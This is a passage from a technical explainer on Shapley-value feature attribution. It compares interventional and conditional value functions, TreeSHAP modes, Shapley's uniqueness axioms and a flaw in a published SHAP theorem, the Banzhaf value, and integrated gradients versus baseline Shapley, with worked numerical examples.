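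A developer can exploit this freedom. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. They then trained it further, with a penalty for any change in its output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. The interventional contribution of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, but the two networks had similar conditional contributions. Frye and colleagues conclude that an interventional audit can miss a bias that the model still has.

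Supporters of the interventional version can answer that zero is the correct contribution, since changing the recorded sex no longer changes the output. If the predictions still differ between men and women, the difference comes from other features. A developer who wants to fix this needs to know which ones, and the interventional contributions are better suited to finding them. The conditional version would also credit sex if the model used a feature that merely happened to be correlated with it.

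Frye and colleagues also built a test with a known answer. In 99% of their synthetic records, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining records, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a model for detecting unusual records, separated the two groups perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct only if the first five features had the five largest contributions. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two thirds were wrong at the highest. These errors occurred because mixing two normal records often creates an outlier. The conditional version made far fewer errors.

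This is good evidence that impossible inputs can distort an explanation. But the researchers based the correct answer on how they generated the data, not on how the forest worked. The first five features are unusual only when compared with the other fifteen, so any model that detects these outliers has to use both groups.

### The causal argument for the interventional version

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. The two are normally the same, but one can enter a different height without changing the person, and doing so doesn't change the weight in the next field. Within this small system, the inputs cause the output and do not affect one another. If someone sets the inputs in S to xS, the others keep their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is

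E[f(R) | do(RS = xS)] = E[f(xS; RN∖S)]

The operator "do", from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, marks values that someone has set rather than observed. The right-hand side is the interventional value function. The argument doesn't require knowing what causes what in the world, because it concerns only the model.

Janzing and colleagues support the argument with experiments on linear models, comparing both versions with βj(xj − E[xj]). The interventional version came closer, but that formula is the interventional contribution for a linear model, so the result was certain apart from sampling error.

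The best reply is that the intervention is well defined but may be irrelevant. For the model 100a − 99b, the contributions 50 and −49½ correctly describe what happens when someone enters (1, 0) or (0, 1). If no real person has those values, a user learns little from these numbers about the predictions the model will make in practice.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They describe interventional contributions as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data", and illustrate each with one case.

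They argue for the interventional version using a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by contribution and set the top ones to their means, one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. No ranking could have done better, because the log-odds are linear in the features and setting a feature to its mean removes exactly its interventional contribution. The result therefore follows from the definition, but that definition suits an applicant who wants to know which inputs raised the score.

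The conditional version did better in biology. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Violating the dummy axiom for the model was an advantage here because a biologist cares about the genes rather than one particular regression.

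An elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, recovered about as many genes with interventional contributions as the lasso did with conditional ones. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation for the lasso took six hours on a laptop. If the goal is to learn about the data, changing the model may work as well as changing how contributions are calculated.

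Frye and colleagues give a more direct reason to call the conditional version true to the data. If a model predicts the true probability of the outcome given all the features, then v(S) is the true probability given only the features in S. A feature's contribution therefore measures how much it helps to predict the outcome. They checked this on drug-use survey data with ten yes-or-no features. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the average conditional contributions of a single forest trained on all ten features. If the model is poor, its contributions no longer measure how much each feature helps to predict the outcome, because they also reflect the model's errors.

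### Adding causal knowledge

Two variants use information about which features cause others in the real world. Causal Shapley values apply the "do" operator to the real features, so setting a feature also changes the features it causes, but not those that cause it. Asymmetric Shapley values can keep the conditional value function, but average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects.

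Suppose a causes b, the two are always equal, and half the population is at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). At (1, 1), the contributions of a and b are:

| Version | Model a | Model b |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | ½ and 0 | 0 and ½ |
| Conditional | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
| Causal | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| Asymmetric | ½ and 0 | ½ and 0 |

For the model that outputs *b*, the causal version gives *a* some credit for its effect on *b*, and the asymmetric version gives *a* all of it. For the model that outputs *a*, neither version gives *b* any credit, because *b* has no effect on *a*. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also holds that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. But the user has to supply the causal structure, and a wrong structure gives wrong contributions.

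### The two modes of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is the fast version of SHAP for models made of decision trees. Its interventional mode computes the interventional contributions from a reference population that the user supplies. Its path-dependent mode needs no reference population. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it.

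These weights reflect only some of the correlations. Suppose 40% of the training records are at (0, 0), 40% at (1, 1), 10% at (1, 0) and 10% at (0, 1). A tree computes ab by splitting on a first and then, if a is 1, on b. If only a is present, the calculation goes to the branch where a is 1. In 80% of the records there, b is 1, so v is 0.8, the conditional value. If only b is present, the calculation averages over the split on a as if b were unknown, so v is 0.5, the interventional value.

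| Method, at the input (1, 1) | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on a first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on b first | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Both trees compute the same function, so the path-dependent mode violates implementation invariance. Frye and colleagues found that the path-dependent results in the drug-use experiment resembled the interventional ones but gave more credit to the most predictive feature. Their explanation is that trees tend to split on such features first. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the method implicitly uses "the distribution generated by the tree", which is generally not the distribution of the data.

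Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that SHAP's tree explainer had changed to the version they recommend. The older mode remained available under the setting "tree_path_dependent", so anyone who reports TreeSHAP results should name the mode they used.

### What happens when people use the explanations

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight value functions on five datasets about financial and medical risk. They also showed the explanations to 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, who made 3,735 case reviews. Conditional contributions were spread over more features than interventional ones and changed more when the input changed slightly.

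No version reliably improved the analysts' accuracy. But with conditional explanations, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times those with no explanation. With interventional explanations, the ratio was 1.11, within the margin of error. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations can make people trust a model more without helping them judge it.

The comparison between versions is less certain than this warning, because some of the measured differences may come from approximation errors. To make computing conditions equal, they trained neural networks to output the contributions directly. The network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation in 63% of cases for the conditional version and 80% for the interventional version. They left out causal variants because these require assumptions or generative models that often don't suit systems that must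 respond within milliseconds.

### Which version for which user

| User | Question | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which inputs does the model use for this prediction? | Interventional |
| Loan applicant | Which entries in my record raised the score? | Interventional |
| Auditor | Does the model use the recorded sex? | Interventional |
| Auditor | Do the predictions carry information about sex, even through other features? | Conditional, with sex on the list of features |
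| Scientist | Which measurements help to predict the outcome? | Conditional, with an accurate model |
| Planner | How would a real change in one feature affect the prediction through the others? | Causal, if the causal structure is known |

An auditor usually needs both versions. If sex has a conditional contribution but no interventional one, the model does not use it directly, and the next step is to find which of the model's inputs are correlated with sex. Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary correlation analysis can also identify these inputs.

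The user can avoid the choice if the correlated features form groups that are independent of one another. Treating each group as a single feature then makes the two versions agree. Height and weight, for example, would get one contribution for body size, with no need to divide it between them.

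## Dividing the difference with the Shapley value

Once the user has chosen the output, the features, the baseline and the value function v, the prediction minus the base value, v(N) − v(∅), must be divided among the features. The Shapley value gives each feature the average change in v when that feature is switched on, taken over all orders in which the features can be switched on. Its main justification is a theorem that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms.

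### Two forms of the formula

For M features, the order form is

φi = (1/M!) Σπ [v(Pπ ∪ {i}) − v(Pπ)]

The sum runs over all M! orders π, and Pπ is the set of features that come before i in the order π. The subset form is

φi = ΣS [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)!/M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

The two forms agree because the amount that i adds depends only on which features are already present, not on the order in which they were added. The features before i are exactly those in S in |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! orders, since there are |S|! ways to arrange S and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the features after i. Collecting the equal terms in the order form gives the subset form. With ten features, this reduces 3,628,800 terms to 512.

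The weights of all the sets of one size add up to 1/M. With ten features, the empty set has a weight of 1/10, and the 126 sets of four features share a total weight of 1/10. A set therefore has the most weight when it contains almost none or almost all of the other features.

### A worked example

Suppose the model is f = 2b + 4ab + 6abc, the baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the explained input is (1, 1, 1). Feature b has an effect by itself, a has an effect only when b is present, and c has an effect only when both a and b are present.

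| Features present | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a | 0 |
| b | 2 |
| c | 0 |
| a and b | 6 |
| a and c | 0 |
| b and c | 2 |
| a, b and c | 12 |

There are 12 units to divide, and six orders:

| Order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| b, c, a | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 2 |

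The subset form gives the same result. For a, the weights are ⅓ for the empty set, ⅙ for b alone, ⅙ for c alone and ⅓ for b and c together. The amounts that a adds to these sets are 0, 4, 0 and 10, so its contribution is 4/6 + 10/3 = 4.

### Shapley's uniqueness theorem

Shapley's axioms apply to a rule that turns any value function v into a list of contributions φi(v):

- Completeness: Σ φi(v) = v(N) − v(∅).
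- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then φi(v) = φj(v).
- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S, then φi(v) = 0.
- Linearity: φi(αv + βw) = αφi(v) + βφi(w) for any value functions v and w and any numbers α and β.

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with the simplest value functions. For any nonempty set T of features, let uT(S) be 1 if S contains every member of T, and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call uT a unanimity game. When the baseline is all zeros and the explained input is all ones, uT is the value function of the product of the features in T. For example, the product ab corresponds to T = {a, b}.

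The axioms allow only one way to divide c × uT, where c is any number. A feature outside T never changes the value, so the dummy axiom gives it zero. If i and j are two members of T and the set S contains neither, adding just one of them to S leaves the other missing, so the value is 0 whichever is added. Symmetry therefore gives all members of T the same amount. By completeness, these amounts sum to c, so each member gets c/|T|.

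Every other value function is a constant, v(∅), plus a weighted sum of unanimity games. We can find the weights by starting with single features and working up to larger sets. The weight cT is v(T) − v(∅) minus the weights of all the smaller nonempty sets inside T. In the example, b alone has a weight of 2, a and b together have 6 − 2 = 4, and all three features have 12 − 2 − 4 = 6. The other four weights are zero. The weights are the coefficients of the model's formula, and also the interaction effects that Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided equally in their version.

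Linearity then gives the contributions for v:

φi = Σ cT/|T|, summed over the sets T that contain i

The constant adds nothing, because every feature is a dummy in a constant function. For the example:

| Part of the model | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4ab | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6abc | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 2 |

So at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and the average over orders does. In each order, the amounts added sum to v(N) − v(∅), because each step starts from the value the previous one reached. A dummy adds zero in every order. If i and j are interchangeable, swapping their places in an order swaps the amounts they add, so their averages are equal. Linearity holds because the rule uses only differences and averages.

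### Young's version

Young proved in 1985 that consistency can replace both dummy and linearity. Van Batenburg (2025) states in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* that, by this theorem, the Shapley value is the only rule with completeness, symmetry and consistency.

Suppose that, for each set of other features present, a feature adds the same amount to the prediction in two models. By consistency, its contribution in either model can't be lower than in the other, so the contributions are equal. A feature's contribution therefore depends only on the amounts it adds.

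This is enough to work out the example. In 2b + 4ab + 6abc, feature c adds the same amounts as it does in 6abc, because the other terms don't contain it. In 6abc, symmetry and completeness give each feature 2, so c also gets 2 in the full model. Feature a adds the same amounts as it does in 4ab + 6abc. In that smaller model, c again gets 2, and a and b are interchangeable, so each gets half of the remaining 8. Feature a therefore gets 4 in the full model too, which leaves 12 − 4 − 2 = 6 for b. The general proof likewise removes the terms that don't contain a given feature.

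The dummy axiom follows from Young's conditions. In a model with a constant output, all features are interchangeable and the difference to divide is zero, so each feature gets zero. A dummy feature in any other model adds the same amounts as it does in the constant model, all zero, so it also gets zero.

### The missing condition in the 2017 theorem

Lundberg and Lee's theorem about completeness, missingness and consistency is false as stated. They based it on Young's theorem but left out symmetry, which they call "redundant in this setting".

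Consider a rule that always switches the features on in the order a, b, c and gives each feature the amount it adds. For abc at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the contributions are (0, 0, 1). The Shapley values are ⅓ each. Yet the fixed-order rule meets all three conditions for every model:

- Completeness holds because the steps lead from the base value to the prediction.
- Missingness holds because a feature that equals its baseline value changes nothing at its turn.
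- Consistency holds because a feature that adds at least as much in every combination also adds at least as much at its one place in the order.

The rule violates only symmetry. The three features play the same part in abc and have equal values, but c gets everything.

An online comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, proves that any weighted average over orders also meets the conditions if the weights are nonnegative, sum to 1 and are the same for all models. It locates the error in line 9 of the proof in the 2017 supplement, which assumes that feature names can't affect the explanation. Van Batenburg uses a similar rule that removes features in a fixed order, and places the error in the same part of the proof.

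The comment doesn't settle this, but weighted averages over orders are not the only rules that meet the three conditions. Another rule starts from the Shapley values and, whenever a and b both differ from their baseline values, adds 5 to the contribution of a and subtracts 5 from that of b. The sum is unchanged, features at their baseline values still get zero, and comparisons between two models at the same input aren't reversed, because a feature's contribution shifts by the same amount under both. The rule therefore meets all three conditions, but at such inputs a gets a contribution of 5 even from a model that ignores every feature. Without symmetry, the conditions don't guarantee the dummy axiom.

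Adding symmetry repairs the theorem, but symmetry must apply only to features that are present in the explained input. Van Batenburg gives an example with two switches, where the output is the number of switches that are on. In the explained input, only the first is on. Missingness gives the second switch zero, and unrestricted symmetry would then give the first switch zero too. But the prediction is 1 and the base value is 0, so completeness would fail. His corrected theorem applies both symmetry and consistency only to present features.

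The formula printed with the theorem also contains an error. It applies the weights for sets without feature i to sets with i, so when every feature is present, one term contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* notes that Lundberg and Lee acknowledged a typo in this formula in an errata document. It also thanks Lundberg for his help but mentions no published correction of the uniqueness claim. In lecture slides, Lee (2022) lists symmetry among the Shapley value's axioms, as game theorists do.

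Pollard and Wray (2025) and Sarpong and Commey (2026) repeat the theorem without adding the missing condition, although both papers also give Shapley's own axioms, which include symmetry.

The error doesn't change any SHAP values, since the Shapley value satisfies symmetry. But it invalidates Lundberg and Lee's argument that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate completeness or consistency. Asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders that put causes before effects, satisfy both but not symmetry. To show that a method such as DeepLIFT violates consistency, one has to either prove that it satisfies symmetry or find an example of the violation.

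### What the theorem takes as given

The corrected theorem applies only after the user has fixed v. If the baseline in the worked example were (0, 0, 1) instead of (0, 0, 0), c would be 1 throughout and the model would reduce to 2b + 10ab. The contributions of a, b and c would be 5, 7 and 0 instead of 4, 6 and 2. Both sets are Shapley values, and each is the only division of its value function that satisfies the axioms.

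Lundberg and Lee acknowledge this limit by stating their result for a given mapping from switches to model inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi describe many ways researchers have defined that mapping, including retraining the model, averaging over several kinds of distribution and using a single baseline. Because these give very different results, Sundararajan and Najmi say the variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is too strong for a user who has a good reason to choose one value function. The theorem can't supply that reason, but it still rules out every other way of dividing the chosen function.

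Sundararajan and Najmi prefer baseline Shapley because the conditional value function can credit features that the model ignores. They also give a separate uniqueness result for baseline Shapley, with extra axioms for continuous features.

The theorem extends to models with several outputs. SHAP users routinely explain each output separately, and Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, prove that Shapley's four axioms require this, so any rule that lets one class's output affect the contributions to another violates at least one axiom. In the proof through unanimity games, c becomes a list of numbers, one for each class. The axioms still give each member of T the amount c/|T|, which divides each number in the list separately.

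### The case for completeness and dummy

Completeness lets a reader account for the whole difference between the prediction and the base value, but it requires the contributions to include a share of every interaction. In the earlier example of ab, removing either feature from the full input lowers the output by 1, and adding either one alone to the baseline leaves it at 0. Each feature's contribution is ½, which matches neither effect. A user who needs only the effects of such changes has little reason to require completeness.

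The dummy axiom is the hardest to dispute if the goal is to know what the model uses, because any nonzero attribution to a feature the model ignores would be false. Crediting unused features that carry information about the data, as in the gene example, requires a different v, but the axiom can stay the same.

### The case for symmetry

Sundararajan and Najmi call symmetry a natural requirement with an obvious justification. If two features play the same part in the model and have the same values, they differ only in their names.

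*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* argues that this justification is stronger for teams than for predictions. A team can subtract the cost of recruiting each member from the value the team produces, and the order of recruitment then doesn't matter. One can't subtract the cost of measuring a feature from a prediction in this way, because the cost is in dollars and the prediction may be a probability. Yet cost often determines which features are measured first. Doctors usually examine an injured arm before ordering an X-ray, and the examination would add little after the X-ray.

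The comment illustrates this with invented probabilities that a health worker has COVID-19. An analyst starts at 0.10 and reaches 0.98 after learning that the worker has no dry cough, a fever and a positive swab test. If the analyst learns about the fever first, it adds 0.10. If the swab result comes first, it raises the probability to 0.96, and the fever then adds only 0.03. The comment suggests giving less weight to orders that start with the swab. In the extreme case, only orders that end with the swab count:

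| Orders | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, equally weighted | −0.033 | 0.072 | 0.842 |
| Only those with the swab last | −0.050 | 0.100 | 0.830 |

Both rows sum to 0.88, apart from rounding. The swab makes the largest contribution in both, but the contributions of the cheaper checks change by a third or more.

Unequal weights suit someone who wants to know what each test adds in a clinic that runs its tests in a fixed order. A model that receives all its inputs at once has no such order, so a developer looking for errors in it would have to invent one. The comment accepts equal weights as a reasonable default for finding errors. A user who chooses unequal weights should publish them, because putting a feature earlier or later can greatly change its contribution.

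### The case for linearity and consistency

Linearity is useful when a model is a weighted sum of other models. In a random forest that averages 500 trees, each feature's contribution is the average of its contributions in the individual trees, so a user can compute it tree by tree.

One objection is that the linearity axiom comes from a different problem. As Sundararajan and Najmi explain, the Shapley value divides the cost of a service among its users, and variants of the axioms appeared earlier in work on cost sharing. Suppose neighbours share the cost of a road and a water pipe. Linearity ensures that each household pays the same total whether the two bills are divided separately or together. This matters to the households because they pay both amounts, but someone reading an explanation of a single neural network usually has no second model to add.

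Linearity also excludes some plausible ways of dividing an interaction. In the model 3a + b + 4ab, evaluated at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, a alone adds 3 and b alone adds 1. One could divide the interaction of 4 in the same 3 to 1 proportion, which gives totals of 6 for a and 2 for b. The Shapley value divides it equally, which gives 5 and 3. Linearity requires 4ab to be divided as if it were the whole model, and symmetry then requires equal shares.

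Young's version faces the same objection. If the model changes to 3a + 3b + 4ab, a still adds 3 when b is absent and 7 when b is present, so consistency requires a's contribution to stay the same. The proportional rule would lower it from 6 to 5, because the two features now have equal effects alone. Anyone who thinks the strength of b should affect a's share of an interaction must reject consistency as well as linearity.

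Equal shares are better understood as a convention for fitting an interaction into one number per feature, because features, unlike neighbours, have no claims that could make an equal division fair. The convention is reasonable when nothing in the model favours one feature over the other, as in 4ab alone. But the 2 units that a and b each receive are not separate effects in the model. A user can avoid the convention by reporting the interaction as its own item. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which assigns amounts to small sets of features as well as to single ones. The explanation is then longer and no longer gives just one number per feature.

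Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit the way the Shapley value does. They showed 30 people a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. They told 52 others a story about three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 and together earned $5, because their profit equalled the highest score. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom when a patient has both, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. The most common answers in both studies agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested.

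These results only weakly support using the axioms to explain models. In the sickness example, completeness and symmetry determine the answer, so the example doesn't test linearity or consistency. The story about the men tests more than those two axioms, but participants had to divide money, which is the problem the Shapley value was designed for. Neither study tested whether the numbers helped anyone understand or predict a model's behaviour.

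### Giving up completeness: the Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value also averages the amounts that a feature adds, but gives every set of other features the same weight:

φi = (1/2^(M − 1)) ΣS [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This is the average amount that i adds if a coin toss decides whether each other feature is present. With ten features, the empty set has a weight of 1/512 instead of 1/10, so the result depends mainly on sets in which about half the other features are present.

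The Banzhaf value satisfies dummy, symmetry, linearity and consistency. It equals the Shapley value with one or two features, but with three or more it can violate completeness. In the worked example, a adds 0, 4, 0 and 10 to the four possible sets, an average of 3.5. The averages for b and c are 5.5 and 1.5, so the three sum to 10.5 instead of 12. The sum can also be too large. If a model returns 1 when at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature changes the output for two of the four sets and gets ½, so the total is 1½ instead of 1.

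The shortfall grows quickly with the number of features in an interaction. In a product of ten features, each one changes the output only when the other nine are all present, so the Banzhaf value gives it 1/512. The ten contributions sum to about 0.02, although the product rises from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/10. The smaller Banzhaf numbers are acceptable for comparing features under random deletion, but they don't add up to the change in the prediction.

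Multiplying all the Banzhaf values by the same factor restores the sum. In the example the factor is 12/10.5, but it differs between models, so the rescaled values violate linearity. The same example shows that removing any one of Shapley's four axioms allows another rule:

| Rule | a | b | c | Sum | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 | None |
| Fixed order a, b, c | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | Symmetry |
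| Banzhaf value | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 | Completeness |
| Rescaled Banzhaf value | 4 | 6.29 | 1.71 | 12 | Linearity |
| Equal shares for all features | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | Dummy |

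## Dividing the difference along a path with integrated gradients

Baseline Shapley switches each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in a single jump. Numerical features can also change gradually and together. Integrated gradients moves all the features along the straight line from the baseline x' to the explained input x, and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes.

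### From the gradient to the contributions

The gradient of f consists of its partial derivatives ∂f/∂xi, each the rate at which the output changes when only feature i changes. An attribution based only on the gradient at the explained input can miss a feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output differs by 1, but the gradient at the input is 0, so x would be attributed none of the difference.

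The solution is to add up the gradient over the whole way. Let γ(t) be a path that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and reaches the explained input when t = 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

Σ ∂f/∂xi(γ(t)) × dγi/dt

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of this rate from 0 to 1 is the total change in output:

f(x) − f(x') = Σ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(γ(t)) × dγi/dt dt

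Each term of the sum is one feature's contribution, so this equation proves completeness. It holds for any path along which f is smooth. A path method is a rule that attributes in this way along a chosen path. On the straight line γ(t) = x' + t(x − x'), feature i moves at the constant speed xi − x'i, which gives integrated gradients:

φi = (xi − x'i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(x' + t(x − x')) dt

A feature's contribution is its change multiplied by the average gradient along the line. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the contribution of x is 2 × ½ = 1. Software averages the gradient at a finite number of points, usually between 20 and 300, which introduces a numerical error.

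Dummy holds because an unused feature has a gradient of zero everywhere, and linearity holds because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Implementation invariance holds because the gradient depends only on the function, even though software computes it backwards through the layers. Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer, can violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for the product abc at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, Deep SHAP gives a, b and c ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network computes (ab)c, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it computes a(bc). Integrated gradients gives each feature ⅓ in both cases.

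### A rule for sharing costs

The formula comes from game theory. Aumann and Shapley introduced the value behind it in 1974 for games with a continuum of players, in which no single player has a noticeable effect. Other researchers later used it to share the cost of a service among its users. Here f is the total cost, the features are the amounts that users demand, and the baseline is no demand. All demands grow from zero in fixed proportions, and each user pays the marginal cost of each unit they add, meaning the cost of one more unit at that point.

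Suppose two users demand 5 and 1 units, and the cost is (a + b)³. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (5, 1), total demand is 6t, so the marginal cost is 3(6t)² = 108t², which averages 36 as t goes from 0 to 1. Each unit therefore costs 36, and the users pay 180 and 36, which add up to the total cost of 6³ = 216.

Baseline Shapley corresponds to another cost-sharing rule, Shapley-Shubik. It is also an average of path methods, because switching features one at a time follows the edges of the box between the baseline and the input.

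| Path from (0, 0) to (5, 1) | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | 125 | 91 |
| b first, then a | 215 | 1 |
| Average of the two (baseline Shapley) | 170 | 46 |
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 180 | 36 |

If one cuts each feature into m equal steps and treats every step as a separate feature, the two methods' attributions converge as m grows. In this example, the Shapley values of a's steps add up to 180 − 10/m, and those of b's steps add up to 36 + 10/m. One step gives 170 and 46, two steps give 175 and 41, and ten steps give 179 and 37. Sundararajan and Najmi explain why. Each order of the steps is a zigzag walk across a grid from the baseline to the input. With many steps, a random order mixes a's and b's steps evenly, so nearly every walk stays close to the diagonal. If f is smooth, the average over the walks approaches the integral along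 the diagonal.

### Where the methods agree and differ

In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show that the two methods agree on any differentiable model that is a sum of one function per feature, and on any product of different features. So they also agree on sums of such terms, including 2b + 4ab + 6abc from the previous section.

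Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley can differ when an interaction contains a power. For ab² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, baseline Shapley gives ½ to each feature, but integrated gradients gives ⅓ to a and ⅔ to b. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, derive the general rule that, with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, while baseline Shapley divides it equally. For a¹⁰⁰b, integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the total to a. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this equitable and call the equal division naive.

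But the exponent depends on how the feature is recorded. If the dataset contains q = b² instead of b, the same model is aq, and integrated gradients gives ½ to each feature. Baseline Shapley gives the same attributions under any one-to-one change of a feature's scale, as long as the user converts the baseline too, because the outputs v(S) stay the same. In cost sharing, this property is called ordinality. Integrated gradients has only the weaker property of affine scale invariance, which covers changes of unit and zero point. Replacing income with its logarithm can therefore change an integrated-gradients attribution even if the predictions stay the same.

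The methods also differ on min(a, b), the smaller of two features. Feature b is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (5, 1), so integrated gradients gives 0 to a and 1 to b. In baseline Shapley, the first feature switched on adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each gets ½ when averaged over both orders.

Sundararajan and Najmi's 2020 preprint gives 2.5 and −1.5 for baseline Shapley in this example. These numbers have the right sum but don't follow from the preprint's own definition. A negative contribution is impossible, because switching on a feature with a positive value never lowers the minimum. The preprint's interpretation, that feature a pushes the minimum up and feature b pushes it down, is therefore also wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues had correctly given ½ and ½ for a similar example in 2017, and they called the choice between the methods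 "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients identifies b as the bottleneck, since a small change in a would leave the output at 1. Baseline Shapley reflects that setting either feature to zero would reduce the output to 0.

### The axiom that each method gives up

Demand monotonicity applies when a model's output never falls as a feature rises. It requires that raising the feature's value, with the other values fixed, never lowers its contribution. Integrated gradients violates this axiom for min(a, b). The table gives an example with b fixed at 1 and a baseline of zeros.

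| a | Output | Integrated gradients: a | Integrated gradients: b | Baseline Shapley: a | Baseline Shapley: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raising a from 0.5 to 2 doubles the output but lowers a's contribution under integrated gradients from 0.5 to 0. Someone comparing the two explanations could wrongly conclude that high values of a reduce the model's output.

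Baseline Shapley violates proportionality. This axiom requires the contributions to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (a + b)³ at (5, 1), the ratio should be 5 to 1, but baseline Shapley gives contributions of 170 and 46, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1.

The violation matters if someone can divide an amount between columns. Suppose a and b are balances owed to two lenders, and the borrower splits the balance of 5 into two accounts of 2.5. Under baseline Shapley, the two accounts together contribute 176.25 instead of 170, although the total debt and the prediction haven't changed. Under integrated gradients, they still contribute 180. Proportionality is less relevant when the features are of different kinds, such as age and income. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks more sensible for sharing costs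 than for explaining models.

### How much they differ on trained models

Feng and colleagues compared the methods on neural networks fitted to 10,000 simulated records with five or eight features. They judged the differences "not excessively big" and recommended choosing by convenience. For tabular data they favour baseline Shapley because it also works on decision trees. A tree's output is a set of flat steps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists, and integrated gradients would miss every jump.

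The differences are larger for images. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) defines a family of methods that includes both baseline Shapley and integrated gradients. Each method puts the pixels in random order, divides them into groups, and moves one group at a time along a straight line from its baseline values to its actual values. Groups of one pixel give baseline Shapley, and a single group of all the pixels gives integrated gradients. For a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, using eight groups closely approximated baseline Shapley. The integrated-gradients maps were further from baseline Shapley than a map of zeros would have been.

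Using groups also saves time. For one photograph and one order, switching the features one at a time took 696 seconds on a ResNet-50 network, while switching them in eight groups took 0.23 seconds.

Schut and colleagues then replaced the highest-ranked pixels with baseline values and averaged the predicted probability as more pixels were replaced, so a lower score is better. On ResNet-50, their eight-group method scored 0.014 and integrated gradients scored 0.060. This test favours baseline Shapley and its approximations because those methods also compute contributions from images that mix original and baseline pixels. Integrated gradients with a black baseline instead uses darker copies of the whole photograph. The result also depends on using the same baseline for the attribution and the test. With black for the attribution and white for the test, integrated gradients did better, scoring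 0.080 against 0.183.

### The uniqueness claims and their repair

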